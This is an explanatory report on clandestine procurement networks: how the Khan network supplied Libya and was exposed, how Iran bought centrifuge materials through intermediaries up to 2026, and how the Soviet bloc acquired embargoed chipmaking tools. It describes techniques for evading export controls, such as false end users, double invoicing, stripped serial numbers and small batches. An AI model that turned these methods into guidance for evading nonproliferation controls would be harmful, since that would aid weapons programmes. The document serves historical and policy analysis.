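The network had tried to get rotors. In late 2000 a Dubai company sent Tradefin a specialised lathe for making them, but according to Meyer's lawyer the special steel was not available in South Africa, so the company gave up. The lathe stood in the factory for months, went back to Dubai in December 2001, and later turned up in Libya. Investigators had still not identified any workshop with a contract for the steel rotating parts by October 2004, when the Pakistani newspaper Dawn summarised a study by the Institute for Science and International Security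 (ISIS), the Washington research group that Albright runs. According to that summary, the network seemed to have had trouble finding one.

Albright and Hinderstein thought that Libya might have changed its plan and intended to make the missing rotors itself in Workshop 1001. According to Tobey (2017), in *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, a study for the CIA's journal, the equipment that American and British teams shipped out in March 2004 included 38 tons of maraging steel and machines for forming metal. That fits this reading, but Libya would then have been using a new workshop and newly trained staff to attempt something that experienced engineers in South Africa had not managed.

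Besides lacking rotors, Libya had received only about two of the 20 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride it had discussed buying from the network, and it had no plant to make its own. Libyan engineers went abroad to study welding, machining and gas handling, but Libya told inspectors that none had practical training in assembling or running centrifuges. A foreign expert had worked on centrifuges in Libya from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing one that ran. In late 2000, Libya started building three small cascades with the older machines from Pakistan. It had finished none by April 2002, when it moved the equipment because it feared discovery.

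Albright and Hinderstein estimated that Libya could have assembled the full plant in four or five years if nobody had exposed the network. This looks optimistic, because it assumes that someone would have solved the rotor problem and that Libyan engineers, who had not yet learned to run a few dozen machines, would have learned to run thousands with foreign help.

The order shows that buying a plant in pieces works for parts such as casings and motor housings, which many firms can make without knowing what they are for. It fails for parts that only a few firms can make from a material that exporters already watch. Missing even one such part leaves the rest of the plant idle, just as a fab would be idle without its lithography machines.

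### How the network came apart

Published accounts credit intelligence agencies, rather than customs checks or suspicious suppliers, with exposing the Libyan deal. Jim Lawler, who led the CIA team, dates the operation to late 1997 or early 1998. In SPYSCAPE's espionage podcast *Special Relationships, Part 3*, he describes how the CIA set up companies abroad that appeared to trade in goods for weapons programmes. Members of Khan's network approached these companies within months. The agencies also intercepted phone calls and emails, which became easier once Khan moved production out of Pakistan.

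The Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005) draws mainly on a British government inquiry to describe what they learned. By April 2000 they knew that Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya, and by September that the network was mass-producing centrifuge parts. In March 2002 they concluded that it had moved its base to Dubai and was manufacturing in Malaysia, and a few months later that it was central to a Libyan weapons programme. In January 2003 British officials thought it would be dangerous to let Khan continue.

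Libya itself approached the British in March 2003, as the Iraq war began. Muammar Gaddafi's son Saif and Libya's intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told them that Libya wanted to "clear the air" about its weapons programmes. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and a British colleague met Libyan officials several times over the summer, but the Libyans would not agree to inspections and, by Lawler's account, denied having a nuclear weapons programme at all.

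In June 2003 the Tinners signed a $1 million contract with a CIA front company. Two months later British intelligence learned that a shipment was on its way from Malaysia to Libya. An MI6 agent inside the network reported that it had left Dubai on a German freighter, the BBC China. American satellites followed the ship through the Suez Canal. On 4 October, with German and Italian consent, it made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of five containers to unload. The ship's papers described the contents as used machine parts.

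The seizure took only a small share of what Libya had ordered. The Malaysian police listed about 25,400 parts of nine types, including 2,208 casings, enough for roughly a fifth of the centrifuges ordered. The seizure also missed a container of P2 parts, which stayed on board and reached Libya in March 2004, when Libya reported it to the IAEA. This was probably the Turkish consignment that Albright and Hinderstein say escaped the search. Tahir claimed that two weeks after the seizure he sent Libya electrical equipment from Alguadis through Dubai, and that nobody stopped it.

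The seizure was more valuable as evidence. Three days later, a British officer told the Libyans about the ship. They replied that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment earlier, and they agreed to let American and British experts visit. On that first visit, in October, the Libyans still concealed much of the nuclear programme. The Americans then gave them a recording of a conversation between Khan and Libya's nuclear chief, according to journalist Judith Miller's *How Gadhafi Lost His Groove*. On the experts' second visit, in December, the Libyans admitted to having a nuclear weapons programme and showed them the warhead documents that Khan had supplied. Libya publicly renounced its weapons programmes on 19 December 2003.

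In September 2003 George Tenet, the director of the CIA, met Musharraf in a New York hotel and showed him Khan's blueprints and drawings. Musharraf hesitated to act against Khan, a national hero, but after Libya's announcement he had little choice. On 4 February 2004 Khan confessed on television to selling nuclear technology abroad, and Musharraf pardoned him at once.

American officials later disagreed about how much the Proliferation Security Initiative, a new agreement among states to cooperate in stopping such cargoes, had contributed to the ship's capture. Condoleezza Rice attributed the capture to the initiative. Tenet wrote that the capture had "almost nothing to do with that program". Tobey, who worked in the Bush administration, thinks the United States would almost certainly have stopped the ship anyway, but that the agreement made it easier because Germany and Italy had both joined.

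The South African equipment was still in Meyer's factory. Tahir had mentioned South Africa to the Malaysian police, but only as a place where Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer in the network, had tried and failed to buy pipes. The lathe in Libya and its shipping records led the Americans to South Africa. In December 2003 they asked South Africa to investigate Tradefin, but the police established only that the company had imported a lathe and sent it back. Wisser urged Meyer to melt the system down and burn the drawings. Meyer refused to destroy something that belonged to a client, and his lawyer said he thought of it as "a work of art". Police raided the factory on 1 September 2004, eight months after Libya gave up its programme, and found the 11 containers and five trunks of designs, manuals and photographs.

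### The dispute over waiting

John Wolf, the State Department's senior non-proliferation official, called the Khan case "a textbook case of government doing things right". Tenet later defended the delay. He argued that acting on the first evidence catches a few people and leaves the rest free to rebuild, so an agency has to wait until it can remove a network "both root and branch". Robert Einhorn, who worked on proliferation at the State Department until August 2001, said that the United States could have stopped the parts of the network it knew about at any time, but that the argument for waiting prevailed.

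Critics pointed to what Khan delivered in the meantime. "I don't see what was gained by waiting," said George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, who noted that Iran had received centrifuge equipment and knowledge and that nobody knew what North Korea had received. Albright and Hinderstein say the United States failed for years to act on hints about the network, including evidence of Pakistani help to Iran, because it put other goals first.

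The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Khan began supplying Iran a decade before Lawler's operation started, so the decision to wait during that operation cannot explain most of what Iran gained. The failure to stop that supply came in the late 1980s and 1990s. The CIA heard in 1989 that Khan was sending Iran designs and parts, but Einhorn recalled that officials later assumed the connection had faded and Khan was travelling mainly to buy.

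The deliveries made while the agencies were watching are harder to defend. North Korea is thought to have received about two dozen centrifuges around 2000. Libya received the warhead plans in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies concluded that Khan was running a smuggling ring and that Libya was probably a customer. Wolf was not sure whether the agencies knew about the plans before Libya handed them over. If they did not, they were not watching Khan closely enough to justify waiting.

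Waiting did produce better evidence. In January 1999 an American official raised Khan's dealings with North Korea with Pakistan's prime minister, who denied that anything nuclear was going on. Former Pakistani officials say that American warnings were too vague to act on, but the blueprints Tenet showed Musharraf were specific. The United States also waited because it needed Pakistan's help against Al Qaeda after the attacks of September 2001, much as it had needed help in Afghanistan in the 1980s, and officials did not want to endanger it.

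The watchers also never saw the whole network. They missed some of the Turkish parts, and the South African factory kept working on the Libyan order for years. Members of the network noticed the surveillance in the summer of 2002. Over the last year of watching, they shredded papers and deleted emails, destroying some of the evidence that the watchers were waiting to collect and making later investigations harder.

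### What became of the members

About 50 people played important parts in the network, and few spent long in prison. Khan spent several years under house arrest and died in 2021. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. He later claimed that he had only followed government orders, which David Albright and Michael Rietz of ISIS do not believe. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under a security law without charging him. Germany sentenced Lerch to five and a half years, of which he served two. South Africa sentenced Wisser and his colleague Daniel Geiges to up to 18 years, but they spent no more than five years under restrictions, mostly house arrest. Meyer gave evidence, and prosecutors dropped the charges against him. Nobody prosecuted the Griffins or anyone at SCOPE.

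The Tinner case lasted longest because of the CIA. American officials pressed Switzerland not to prosecute, and in 2007 the Swiss cabinet secretly ordered the destruction of most of the evidence, about 900,000 files. Prosecutors rebuilt the case from copies that the order had missed (Albright and Rietz, *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case*). In September 2012 the three men admitted that they had knowingly helped Libya's weapons programme. The court sentenced Urs to 50 months and Marco to 41, which they had already served while awaiting trial, and Friedrich received a suspended sentence of two years (DW, 2012).

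The judges accepted the plea deal reluctantly. They found that the family had received 25.6 million Swiss francs, 22.5 million of it from Tahir, and suspected that some of the money was hidden. They also doubted that the Tinners had worked for the CIA out of principle, since the family feared the consequences of refusing and Tahir was slow to pay them. According to press reports, Urs had been helping the agency since 2000 or 2001, but Friedrich testified that he had made the first contact himself, and his account suggested that the work began only in 2003. If the press reports were right, the CIA had a source in the network before SCOPE made its first part, which matters to the dispute over waiting.

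### Whether it could happen again

No comparable network has appeared in the two decades since, according to Daniel Salisbury's RUSI commentary. Iran and North Korea have gone on to build much larger centrifuge programmes, but mostly with their own buyers, as Pakistan did in the 1970s. Salisbury gives reasons to think Khan's service was worth less than it seemed. Some goods were so bad that Khan had to replace them, prices were high, and customers still had to learn how to run the machines. Determined states may not need such a supplier, because more of the technology is now public and more firms can make the parts.

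He sees North Korea as the most likely successor. It can already enrich uranium and build bombs, it buys parts abroad through its own networks, and it has sold nuclear technology before, including a reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007. Any new sales would probably need approval from the top of the government, so someone like Khan acting on his own there is unlikely.

Governments tightened the rules after 2003. In April 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to adopt export controls. A month later the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to adopt "catch-all" rules, which let a government block the sale of an unlisted item that it suspects is for a nuclear weapons programme. Such a rule works only if somebody is suspicious, and there is no sign that the company that sold SCOPE its aluminium suspected anything.

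The designs are the hardest part of the network to recover. The IAEA found that members had stored much of their sensitive information electronically, including material on warheads. According to Swissinfo, Switzerland destroyed its remaining copies of the Tinner files under IAEA supervision, except for a few documents it gave to the agency. Albright and Rietz wrote in 2012 that the Tinners were still suspected of having centrifuge and weapon designs.

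## Iran: front companies and centrifuge materials

Iran was Khan's first known foreign buyer, and it got much further than Libya. Libya ordered a finished plant, while Iran bought designs and parts and took about twenty years to learn to build centrifuges in quantity. By November 2013 it had installed more than 18,000. Because Iran was building its own centrifuges, its agents abroad were looking mostly for materials, small parts and instruments that Iranian factories could not make, or could not make well enough.

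### From Khan's parts to Iran's own centrifuges

In 1987 the Khan network began supplying Iran with parts and incomplete designs for the P1, a Pakistani centrifuge based on a Dutch one. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021), a study for the website Iran Watch, reports that in the mid-1990s the network sent fuller designs and more parts for the P1 and the more powerful P2. Some of the parts had already been used to enrich uranium in Pakistan.

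Iranian engineers first successfully ran the IR-1, their copy of the P1, in the late 1990s. They tested machines at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, until 2003. They completed the first 164-machine cascade in March 2006, and by November 2007 they had 18 cascades enriching uranium at Natanz, in central Iran. Pakistan had enriched its first uranium a little over two years after Khan came home. It had Khan and his list of Urenco's suppliers, while Iran had incomplete drawings and a seller in another country.

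### What Iran still had to import

The IR-1 has aluminium rotor tubes, but the bellows that join them are made of maraging steel. Its top bearings need ring magnets, and later Iranian models have carbon-fibre rotors. Every enrichment plant also needs pressure transducers, gauges that convert gas pressure into an electrical signal. Because uranium hexafluoride is very corrosive, only a few companies make gauges that are accurate enough and can survive it, and even these wear out. *Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020), a collection of smuggling cases from Albright's research group, ISIS, reports that Iran tried to make its own transducers but still needed foreign components.

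When Albright and colleagues wrote, Iran could make only the weaker grades of carbon fibre. The raw fibre keeps for five years at most, so Iran needed regular deliveries rather than one large stock, just as a fab needs regular deliveries of gases and chemicals. Few companies make strong carbon fibre, but many dealers resell it, and Iran often went to the dealers.

The table lists the best-documented attempts to buy such goods from 2008 on.

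| Goods | When | Amount | Route | Did they reach Iran? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon fibre | 2008 | About $28,000 worth | United States, Europe, Dubai | Apparently |
| Maraging steel | 2008–09 | 20 tons | United States, China | No sign of it |
| Carbon fibre | 2009 | 3.1 tonnes | United States, Britain, Dubai | No, Britain seized it |
| Pressure transducers | 2009–11 | 1,185 | United States, Shanghai, Hong Kong | Yes |
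| Carbon fibre | 2010 | 1.1 tonnes | China, Malaysia, Bahrain | No, Bahrain seized it |
| Ring magnets | 2011 | 100,000 | China | Unknown |
| Carbon fibre | 2013 | More than 5 tons ordered | United States, Georgia | Apparently |

The carbon fibre from the United States may have been for missiles. It went to a private company in Tehran whose customers are not public.

### Pressure transducers through Shanghai

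In February 2009 Eyvaz Technic, a Tehran company that supplied the centrifuge programme, wanted 790 pressure transducers and could no longer buy them directly in England. It asked Seyed Jamili, an Iranian trader, to get them. Since 2005 Jamili had worked with Sihai Cheng, a Chinese middleman in Shanghai. MKS Instruments, a Massachusetts company, makes some of the best transducers. American law required a licence to export them to China and banned exporting them to Iran.

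Cheng first approached MKS's Shanghai subsidiary and told the staff that his customer was in Singapore. They refused to deal with him when he would not name the customer. Through a friend he then found the subsidiary's local agent, Wang Ping. Wang said the goods must not go to the Middle East, and worried that MKS could trace them by their serial numbers. The size of the order persuaded him, and Cheng told Jamili they had been lucky to find someone who "LOVES MONEY TOO MUCH".

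Starting in 2007, a group at MKS Shanghai led by the sales manager, Qiang Hu, sold transducers to customers who could not legally have them. A typical licence let one customer receive a fixed number over two years, so the group ordered extra units in the names of real customers and sold them to someone else. It also used companies that Wang had set up as false end users, one of which supposedly made medical cleaning equipment. Headquarters believed the paperwork and used it to apply for American licences. The group kept two sets of books and showed the false one to the company's auditors.

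Hu's group marked up the transducers by about 40 percent on average. It delivered over $6.5 million worth to unauthorised customers, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Chinese Man Convicted on Charges of Exporting U.S.-Origin Pressure Transducers to Iran*. Most of those customers remain unidentified.

Cheng told Jamili that MKS thought his gauges were going to Chinese solar and semiconductor firms. It was a good cover story because chip factories use the same kind of gauge in large numbers.

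Iran received 1,185 transducers in eleven shipments between April 2009 and early 2011. Its buyers asked for batches of 50 to 150 to avoid attracting attention. By then, European companies and governments looked into any enquiry for more than 50, which may be one reason the Iranians turned to China. Cheng removed the serial numbers in Shanghai's free trade zone, according to the Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Guilty of Supplying Iran with Goods*, and sent the transducers on by courier from Hong Kong. His customers in Tehran then began to doubt that they were American, and he had to send photographs of them in their original boxes. Iran paid more than $1.8 million in all. After haggling, it paid a little under $1,800 each for the first units, while an ordinary customer paid $1,000 to $1,200.

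Albright, an expert witness for the prosecution, and his colleagues estimate that Iran's two main plants needed about 1,160 transducers by early 2012 and 1,780 a year later. If so, Cheng supplied enough for every cascade Iran had installed by early 2012. The estimate rests partly on photographs of Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, touring Natanz in 2008 with MKS gauges visible on the equipment. The photographs were taken a year before Cheng's first shipment, so Iran must already have had another source, which Albright and his colleagues suspect may have been the same Shanghai office.

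American investigators took about five years to stop the scheme. One of the few signs visible from the United States was an unusual rise in transducer shipments to Shanghai, which could equally have reflected strong legitimate sales by the office there. Authorities arrested Hu in May 2012 while he was visiting Massachusetts, and a court later sentenced him to 34 months in prison. His arrest left Cheng without his supplier. British police arrested Cheng in February 2014, when he came to Britain for a football match, and the FBI recovered evidence from his computer. The case file eventually included more than 60,000 lines of chat with Jamili.

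Cheng pleaded guilty and in January 2016 was sentenced to nine years in prison, then the longest US sentence for export violations, according to ICE's *Chinese national sentenced to 9 years for providing US goods*. Eleven days earlier, the US government had told prosecutors to drop the charges against Jamili, who was in Iran, as part of a deal to free Americans held there.

Licensing, end-user checks and company audits were all in place, but they failed because the people who were supposed to vouch for the customers were inventing those customers. The gauges also came by parcel, so nobody from the Massachusetts manufacturer had to visit the supposed customers to install them, as a toolmaker's engineers would to install a machine in a fab.

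### The 20 tons of maraging steel

In July 2012 American prosecutors charged Parviz Khaki, an Iranian, and Zongcheng Yi, a resident of China, with trying to buy American goods for centrifuges, according to the Department of Justice's *Two Indicted for Alleged Efforts to Supply Iran with U.S.-Materials*. These are allegations, not court findings.

In December 2008 Khaki asked a contact in China to get 20 tons of American maraging steel for a customer in Iran, about a fifth of the amount Iraq had ordered. He later discussed the same quantity with Yi, who was in touch with an American company. In March 2009 Khaki started writing to an undercover federal agent who was posing as an illegal exporter. The agent told Khaki that the company could not lawfully sell him the steel but that he, the agent, might be able to ship it for a fee. Khaki asked about price and payment, and in one message described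 the steel as "limited material and danger goods".

He also asked for aluminium rods, and insisted on American ones because his customer had found Chinese alloy to be poor. He asked the agent for a mass spectrometer, an instrument that measures isotopes, and said it was for analysing uranium hexafluoride, which left little doubt that the customer was enriching uranium. Two lathes and some nickel alloy wire did reach Iran through Hong Kong in 2009.

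Khaki was still sending the agent requests in January 2011. Philippine authorities arrested him in May 2012, and Yi was still at large when prosecutors announced the charges. As in the Pervez case, the buyer ended up dealing with an undercover agent because he had trouble finding a willing seller of maraging steel. This time the investigators let the correspondence run for almost two years and learned much of what Iran was short of.

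### The 100,000 magnets

In late 2011 an Iranian trading company, Jahan Tech Rooyan Pars, posted an enquiry on a Chinese commercial website for 100,000 ring magnets. Each centrifuge uses two in its top bearing, so this was enough for 50,000 machines, more than five times as many as Iran had, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013). Albright published a copy of the enquiry in February 2013 and concluded that the magnets matched the IR-1 centrifuge. Nobody has shown publicly whether Iran received any.

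Critics pointed out that the magnets were much weaker than those on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list. Dalnoki-Veress and Lewis (2013) replied in *Ring Magnets* that the magnets Pakistan had tried to buy in Germany in 1991 for its P2 centrifuges were weaker still. They argued that the control threshold is a compromise between security and trade, and that a centrifuge design more than thirty years old may not need magnets above it.

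That makes a centrifuge use possible, but weak ring magnets also have plenty of ordinary uses, and a secret buyer would be unlikely to post such an order on an open website. The buyer's record is stronger evidence. In November 2010, Bahraini customs seized 1.1 tonnes of controlled carbon fibre on its way from China to an address in Shiraz that matched this company's. The United States sanctioned the company in 2014 for trying to buy carbon fibre, and its announcement also mentioned the magnets. A centrifuge use is therefore more likely than not. If that is right, the company had good reason not to hide the order, since only the "catch-all" rules covered such weak magnets.

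### How shortages shaped Iran's centrifuges

Khan sold Iran the P2, a maraging steel centrifuge that Iran could not readily build. In 2004 an Iranian contractor told the IAEA that limits on domestic production had led him to simplify the design to a shorter machine with one carbon-fibre rotor. It ran more slowly and enriched less, but was less likely to break apart.

Iran then developed the IR-2m and the IR-4, which were more powerful. According to Voûte and Lincy, the only visible difference between them is that the IR-2m has maraging steel bellows and the IR-4 has carbon-fibre ones. Iran may have wanted at least one model whose rotor did not depend on imported steel. When it could not get a steady supply of the grade of carbon fibre it wanted, it looked for a more common grade that was also stronger.

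For years Iran relied on the IR-1, which needs less of these materials. By late 2013 it had 18,000 IR-1s but had installed only about 1,000 IR-2m machines at Natanz, and it had not enriched any uranium with the IR-2ms. Shortages were probably not the only reason, since the new models still needed testing, and the 2015 nuclear deal put most of Iran's centrifuges into storage and barred it from accumulating enriched uranium from advanced ones.

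Moving to carbon fibre made Iran more dependent on one import but probably reduced its need for others. Some experts estimate that an IR-2m does the work of four or five IR-1s, so a plant with the same output would need far fewer machines, and therefore fewer magnets and gauges and a smaller building. Voûte and Lincy worried that this would make a secret plant easier to hide.

Iran resumed enriching with advanced centrifuges in 2019, after the United States left the nuclear deal. By August 2021 it had installed about 1,700 machines of the three main advanced types. By June 2025 it had about 14,700 advanced centrifuges, according to an Institute for Science and International Security estimate reported by Iran International. Albright and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such an expansion would require regular deliveries of many tonnes of carbon fibre, so Iran must have found a supply.

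Iran may have obtained some of its centrifuge materials abroad. *US targets multiple procurement networks supporting Iran's proliferation-sensitive programs*, a summary of a US Treasury notice by the Azerbaijani news agency Report, describes networks in Iran, Türkiye, Oman and Germany that bought carbon fibre and resins. Their customers included TESA, the company that makes Iran's centrifuges, and several missile and military bodies. In 2019 the United States had also sanctioned Chinese aluminium manufacturers for allegedly supplying TESA, in one case through a front company in Belgium. Peel (2019), in *US Designates New Iran Centrifuge Material Supply Networks*, points out that if the allegations are true, the sales bypassed the procurement channel that the 2015 deal had set up for such goods.

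Iranian industry may also have improved, but too little has been published outside Iran to tell how much of the carbon fibre was made domestically. In September 2019 the IAEA, which had inspectors in Iran, reported that the country was making rotors from carbon fibre the agency was not monitoring.

### What exposed the plants and what exposed the purchases

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, publicly revealed Natanz as a secret nuclear site. The source of the group's information is still disputed, and some suspect it was an intelligence service. IAEA inspectors first visited Natanz in February 2003.

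Inspections then exposed the purchases from Khan. Iran had claimed it developed its centrifuges without foreign help, but samples taken in 2003 contained traces of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared making. Iran then admitted importing parts, which were second-hand, and said the traces came from them. In 2005 the IAEA concluded that most of the contamination had probably come from abroad. Soon after Iran's admission, Libya's disclosures revealed much of what was still unknown about the purchases.

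In autumn 2009, Western governments exposed Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, which Iran had been building inside a mountain. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran meant to make weapon-grade uranium there. Cheng's first four shipments, 185 transducers in all, reached Iran between April and August of that year. Prosecutors emphasized the timing at his sentencing, according to the Department of Justice's *Extradited Chinese National Sentenced to Nine Years for Providing U.S. Goods*. But no public evidence suggests that the shipments helped anyone find Fordow. Western governments announced the plant almost three years before Hu's arrest, and knowledge of the plant later made the purchases look so serious. Intelligence agencies may have been following other orders for Fordow that they have never described.

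The purchases were discovered in other ways. British authorities seized the 2009 carbon fibre on its way to Dubai, and Bahraini customs acted on an intelligence tip. An undercover agent exposed the steel buyers, and the magnet buyer had advertised for magnets. None of these discoveries is known to have led to a secret plant. The air waybill seized in the Bahraini case gave an address, but it was a science park in Shiraz. Purchases can still reveal the scale of a programme and what it lacks.

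Satellite images can lead inspectors to a site, though sometimes too late. In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security published images of Iran clearing Lavisan-Shian, a site in Tehran where scientists had worked on nuclear weapons, and the IAEA used them to ask for access. Iran had cleared the ground so thoroughly that inspectors could not take useful samples, according to the Institute's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025).

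### After the strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites over twelve days. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025) judged that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the nearly 22,000 centrifuges installed at three enrichment sites, along with Iran's ability to make more. It is harder to know what was in storage, because Iran had removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA (2025) reported that it could never reconstruct how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had made. Some of these may have been elsewhere during the attacks.

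UN sanctions on Iran resumed in September 2025. A few days later, the United States announced measures against 44 people and organisations, according to the State Department's *Supporting Snapback of UN Sanctions on Iran with Additional Sanctions* (2025). Six of them had ties to SPND, a military research body that American officials regard as the successor to Iran's old nuclear weapons programme. In August 2025, Iran International's *Iran runs covert nuclear procurement network with Vienna-based front firms* (2025) had alleged that SPND was buying through small companies in Austria, one of them registered at a residential address. That company's manager denied any link to Iran's nuclear programme.

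The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, starting a war that was still unresolved in the autumn. In August the Treasury Department sanctioned nearly 60 people, companies and ships, some of them for buying nuclear and missile technology. Another 13 followed on 29 September over weapons and components, including some based in Russia, China, Hong Kong and Pakistan (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*). Officials had also focused on missiles and drones in autumn 2025, when they wrote that Iran was trying to rebuild what the June war had destroyed (Treasury Department, *Treasury Disrupts Iran's Transnational Missile and UAV Procurement Networks*). Iran may be rebuilding its missiles first, or its buyers of centrifuge materials may be better hidden.

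Ephraim Asculai, an Israeli nuclear expert, thinks the strikes caused a long delay but Iran can still rebuild, according to Israel National News' *The threat from Isfahan* (2026). He worries most about Isfahan, where Iran declared a new enrichment plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the first strikes. Inspectors have never been inside it, and Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network that the strikes targeted. But in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

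## The Soviet bloc: covert purchases of chipmaking equipment

In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet Union and its allies acquired large numbers of Western chipmaking tools, many of them under embargo. They wanted finished machines, whereas Iran's agents abroad mostly wanted materials and small parts. The Soviet bloc's purchases are the closest precedent for secretly equipping a fab, although the Soviets were hiding the purchases more than the plants.

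### CoCom and the Soviet buyers

Western governments ran the embargo through the Coordinating Committee, or CoCom, which they set up in 1949 to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. By 1985 it had 15 members: the United States, Canada, Japan, Turkey and 11 Western European countries. Each enforced the controls under its own laws. Austria, Switzerland and Sweden were neutral and did not join, which made them useful to smugglers. Swiss officials cited neutrality and business secrecy in refusing to help American investigators trace diverted goods, according to *Transfer of United States High Technology to the Soviet Union* (1982), the record of hearings held that May by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

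The CIA had published an unclassified report on the subject a month earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the agency expected the Soviets to step up their efforts to acquire technology, including complete industrial processes in microelectronics. A longer update, the Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), drew heavily on the Soviets' own assessments of what they had obtained.

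The report describes two programmes. The Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated weapons development, collected single items for Soviet engineers to study and copy. It relied mostly on the intelligence services to get them. The Ministry of Foreign Trade, which had many intelligence officers on its staff, bought equipment in bulk for production lines. The table gives examples of what the second programme obtained in two consecutive years of the early 1970s. A dash means the report gives no figure.

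| Equipment | What it does | First year | Next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystal pullers | Grow the silicon crystals that become wafers | 30 | 24 |
| Diffusion furnaces | Heat wafers to change how the silicon conducts | 99 | 64 |
| Epitaxial reactors | Grow thin layers of crystal on wafers | – | 3 |
| Pattern generators and photorepeaters | Make the masks that carry the circuit pattern | – | 6 |
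| Mask aligners | Print the pattern onto wafers | 10 | – |
| Circuit testers | Check finished chips | 3 | 1 |

In about ten years the Soviets acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment, covering every stage from preparing silicon to testing finished chips. That is roughly as many tools as Intel planned for its two newest Arizona fabs combined. Not all of the equipment was smuggled, because the total includes machines that were not under embargo. The Pentagon also had a reason to favor a high count, because it wanted tighter controls.

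The Soviets also bought materials in bulk. Before 1980 they legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted the sales, the Soviets kept buying through middlemen.

The report identifies more than 300 firms in over 30 countries that diverted goods, mostly through Europe but increasingly through Asia. They falsified licences, misdescribed equipment and invented end users. Many of the diverters were independent traders who worked for a fee and often signed their contracts in Moscow, out of reach of Western police. The most prolific may have been Richard Mueller, a West German who at one time had more than 75 firms. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 Swedish and West German authorities seized much of his last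 known consignment, seven American computers that the Soviets could have used to design chips.

The Department of Defense thought that manufacturers had rarely taken part knowingly. Exceptions included two Silicon Valley firms that pleaded guilty to export violations involving lithography equipment after testimony from John Marshall, a businessman who had worked alongside Mueller.

### Werner Bruchhausen's companies

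In October 1974 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German, set up four electronics companies at one address in Marina del Rey, near Los Angeles. He later added eight more in California and used others in West Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Anatoli Maluta, a naturalised American born in Kharkov, ran the California side with Sabina Dorn Tittel. Between 1977 and 1980 they bought over $10.5 million of equipment, most of it under export control, and shipped it abroad in more than 300 consignments without proper licences.

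*Werner Bruchhausen (born 1939)*, a website that collects documents on the case, reproduces an appeals court's account of his method. Bruchhausen's agents assured manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States. They prepared two invoices for each shipment, one for Bruchhausen with the real value and one for customs with a tenth of it, because he thought officials were less likely to open low-value shipments. On export declarations they described computers and military communications equipment as "electrical" or "meters". The goods went to firms in West Germany, and most then continued through Switzerland or Austria to the Soviet bloc.

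Lara Baker, a computing expert at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reviewed the shipping records for the US Customs Service. He told the Senate hearings that the purchases included at least one complete, medium-sized chip plant. He listed saws for cutting silicon crystals, equipment for making masks, computers for designing circuits, testers, and machines that separate, wire and package the chips. The buyers knew what they wanted "right down to the model number" and were interested only in the latest equipment. They usually took four of everything, which Baker thought meant two for production and two for spare parts.

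"Complete" was probably too strong, because Baker's list has no machines for printing or etching the circuit pattern. Marshall looked at a list of illegal exports from the same years and saw mostly test equipment and systems for writing software, with only one type of machine for processing wafers. The Soviets could have got the remaining tools from Mueller and others, so Bruchhausen's network was more likely one of several suppliers to their chip plants than the sole supplier of one.

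### What the suppliers noticed

The first warnings about the network came in two anonymous letters, which the American consulate in Düsseldorf received in June 1977 and February 1978. The first letter, signed "former employee", said the network was assembling a complete system for making semiconductors. The Commerce Department, which enforced the export rules, had both letters by May 1978 but did not investigate. It had about eight investigators for the whole country and five or six cargo inspectors, five of whom worked at one New York airport.

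In July 1978 Maluta ordered a Micralign, a lithography machine, from Perkin-Elmer of Connecticut for just over $150,000. The company heard that the Soviets were offering several million dollars for a Micralign, looked into Maluta's firm and in April 1979 reported it as a probable front. A Commerce Department agent went to see Maluta, who said that he knew little about export rules and offered to cancel the order, and the agent took the matter no further.

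Fairchild, a Californian company, had already sold Maluta seven systems for testing memory chips. He never bought installation or maintenance. He would not let Fairchild's staff see the machines, claiming that he made alarm systems for air forces and nuclear plants and that their security rules kept visitors out. When he ordered eight more systems for over $1.3 million in August 1979, Fairchild held up delivery. One of its sales managers checked with the FBI and military intelligence, was told that neither objected, and recommended going ahead. The company still wrote to the Commerce Department in January 1980.

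Documents that investigators later seized in West Germany include a contract to deliver one such system to Moscow for $1.5 million, about nine times the average price of the eight that Maluta ordered the same month. The Moscow price may have covered extras.

In March 1980 a more experienced Commerce agent, Robert Rice, began to connect the reports. Watkins-Johnson, which made microwave receivers, had noticed that the customer kept changing its name. Maluta had said that one receiver was for an army base in Arizona, so Rice called the base and learned that it had no contract with him. Rice took the case to a federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, who brought in about 15 customs agents. In May the agents searched the network's offices with West German customs, and sent one shipment on to Moscow with sand in place of the equipment.

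Fairchild found it strange that Maluta refused installation and repair. But it had been selling to him for more than two years before it wrote to the government, and his explanation satisfied some of its staff.

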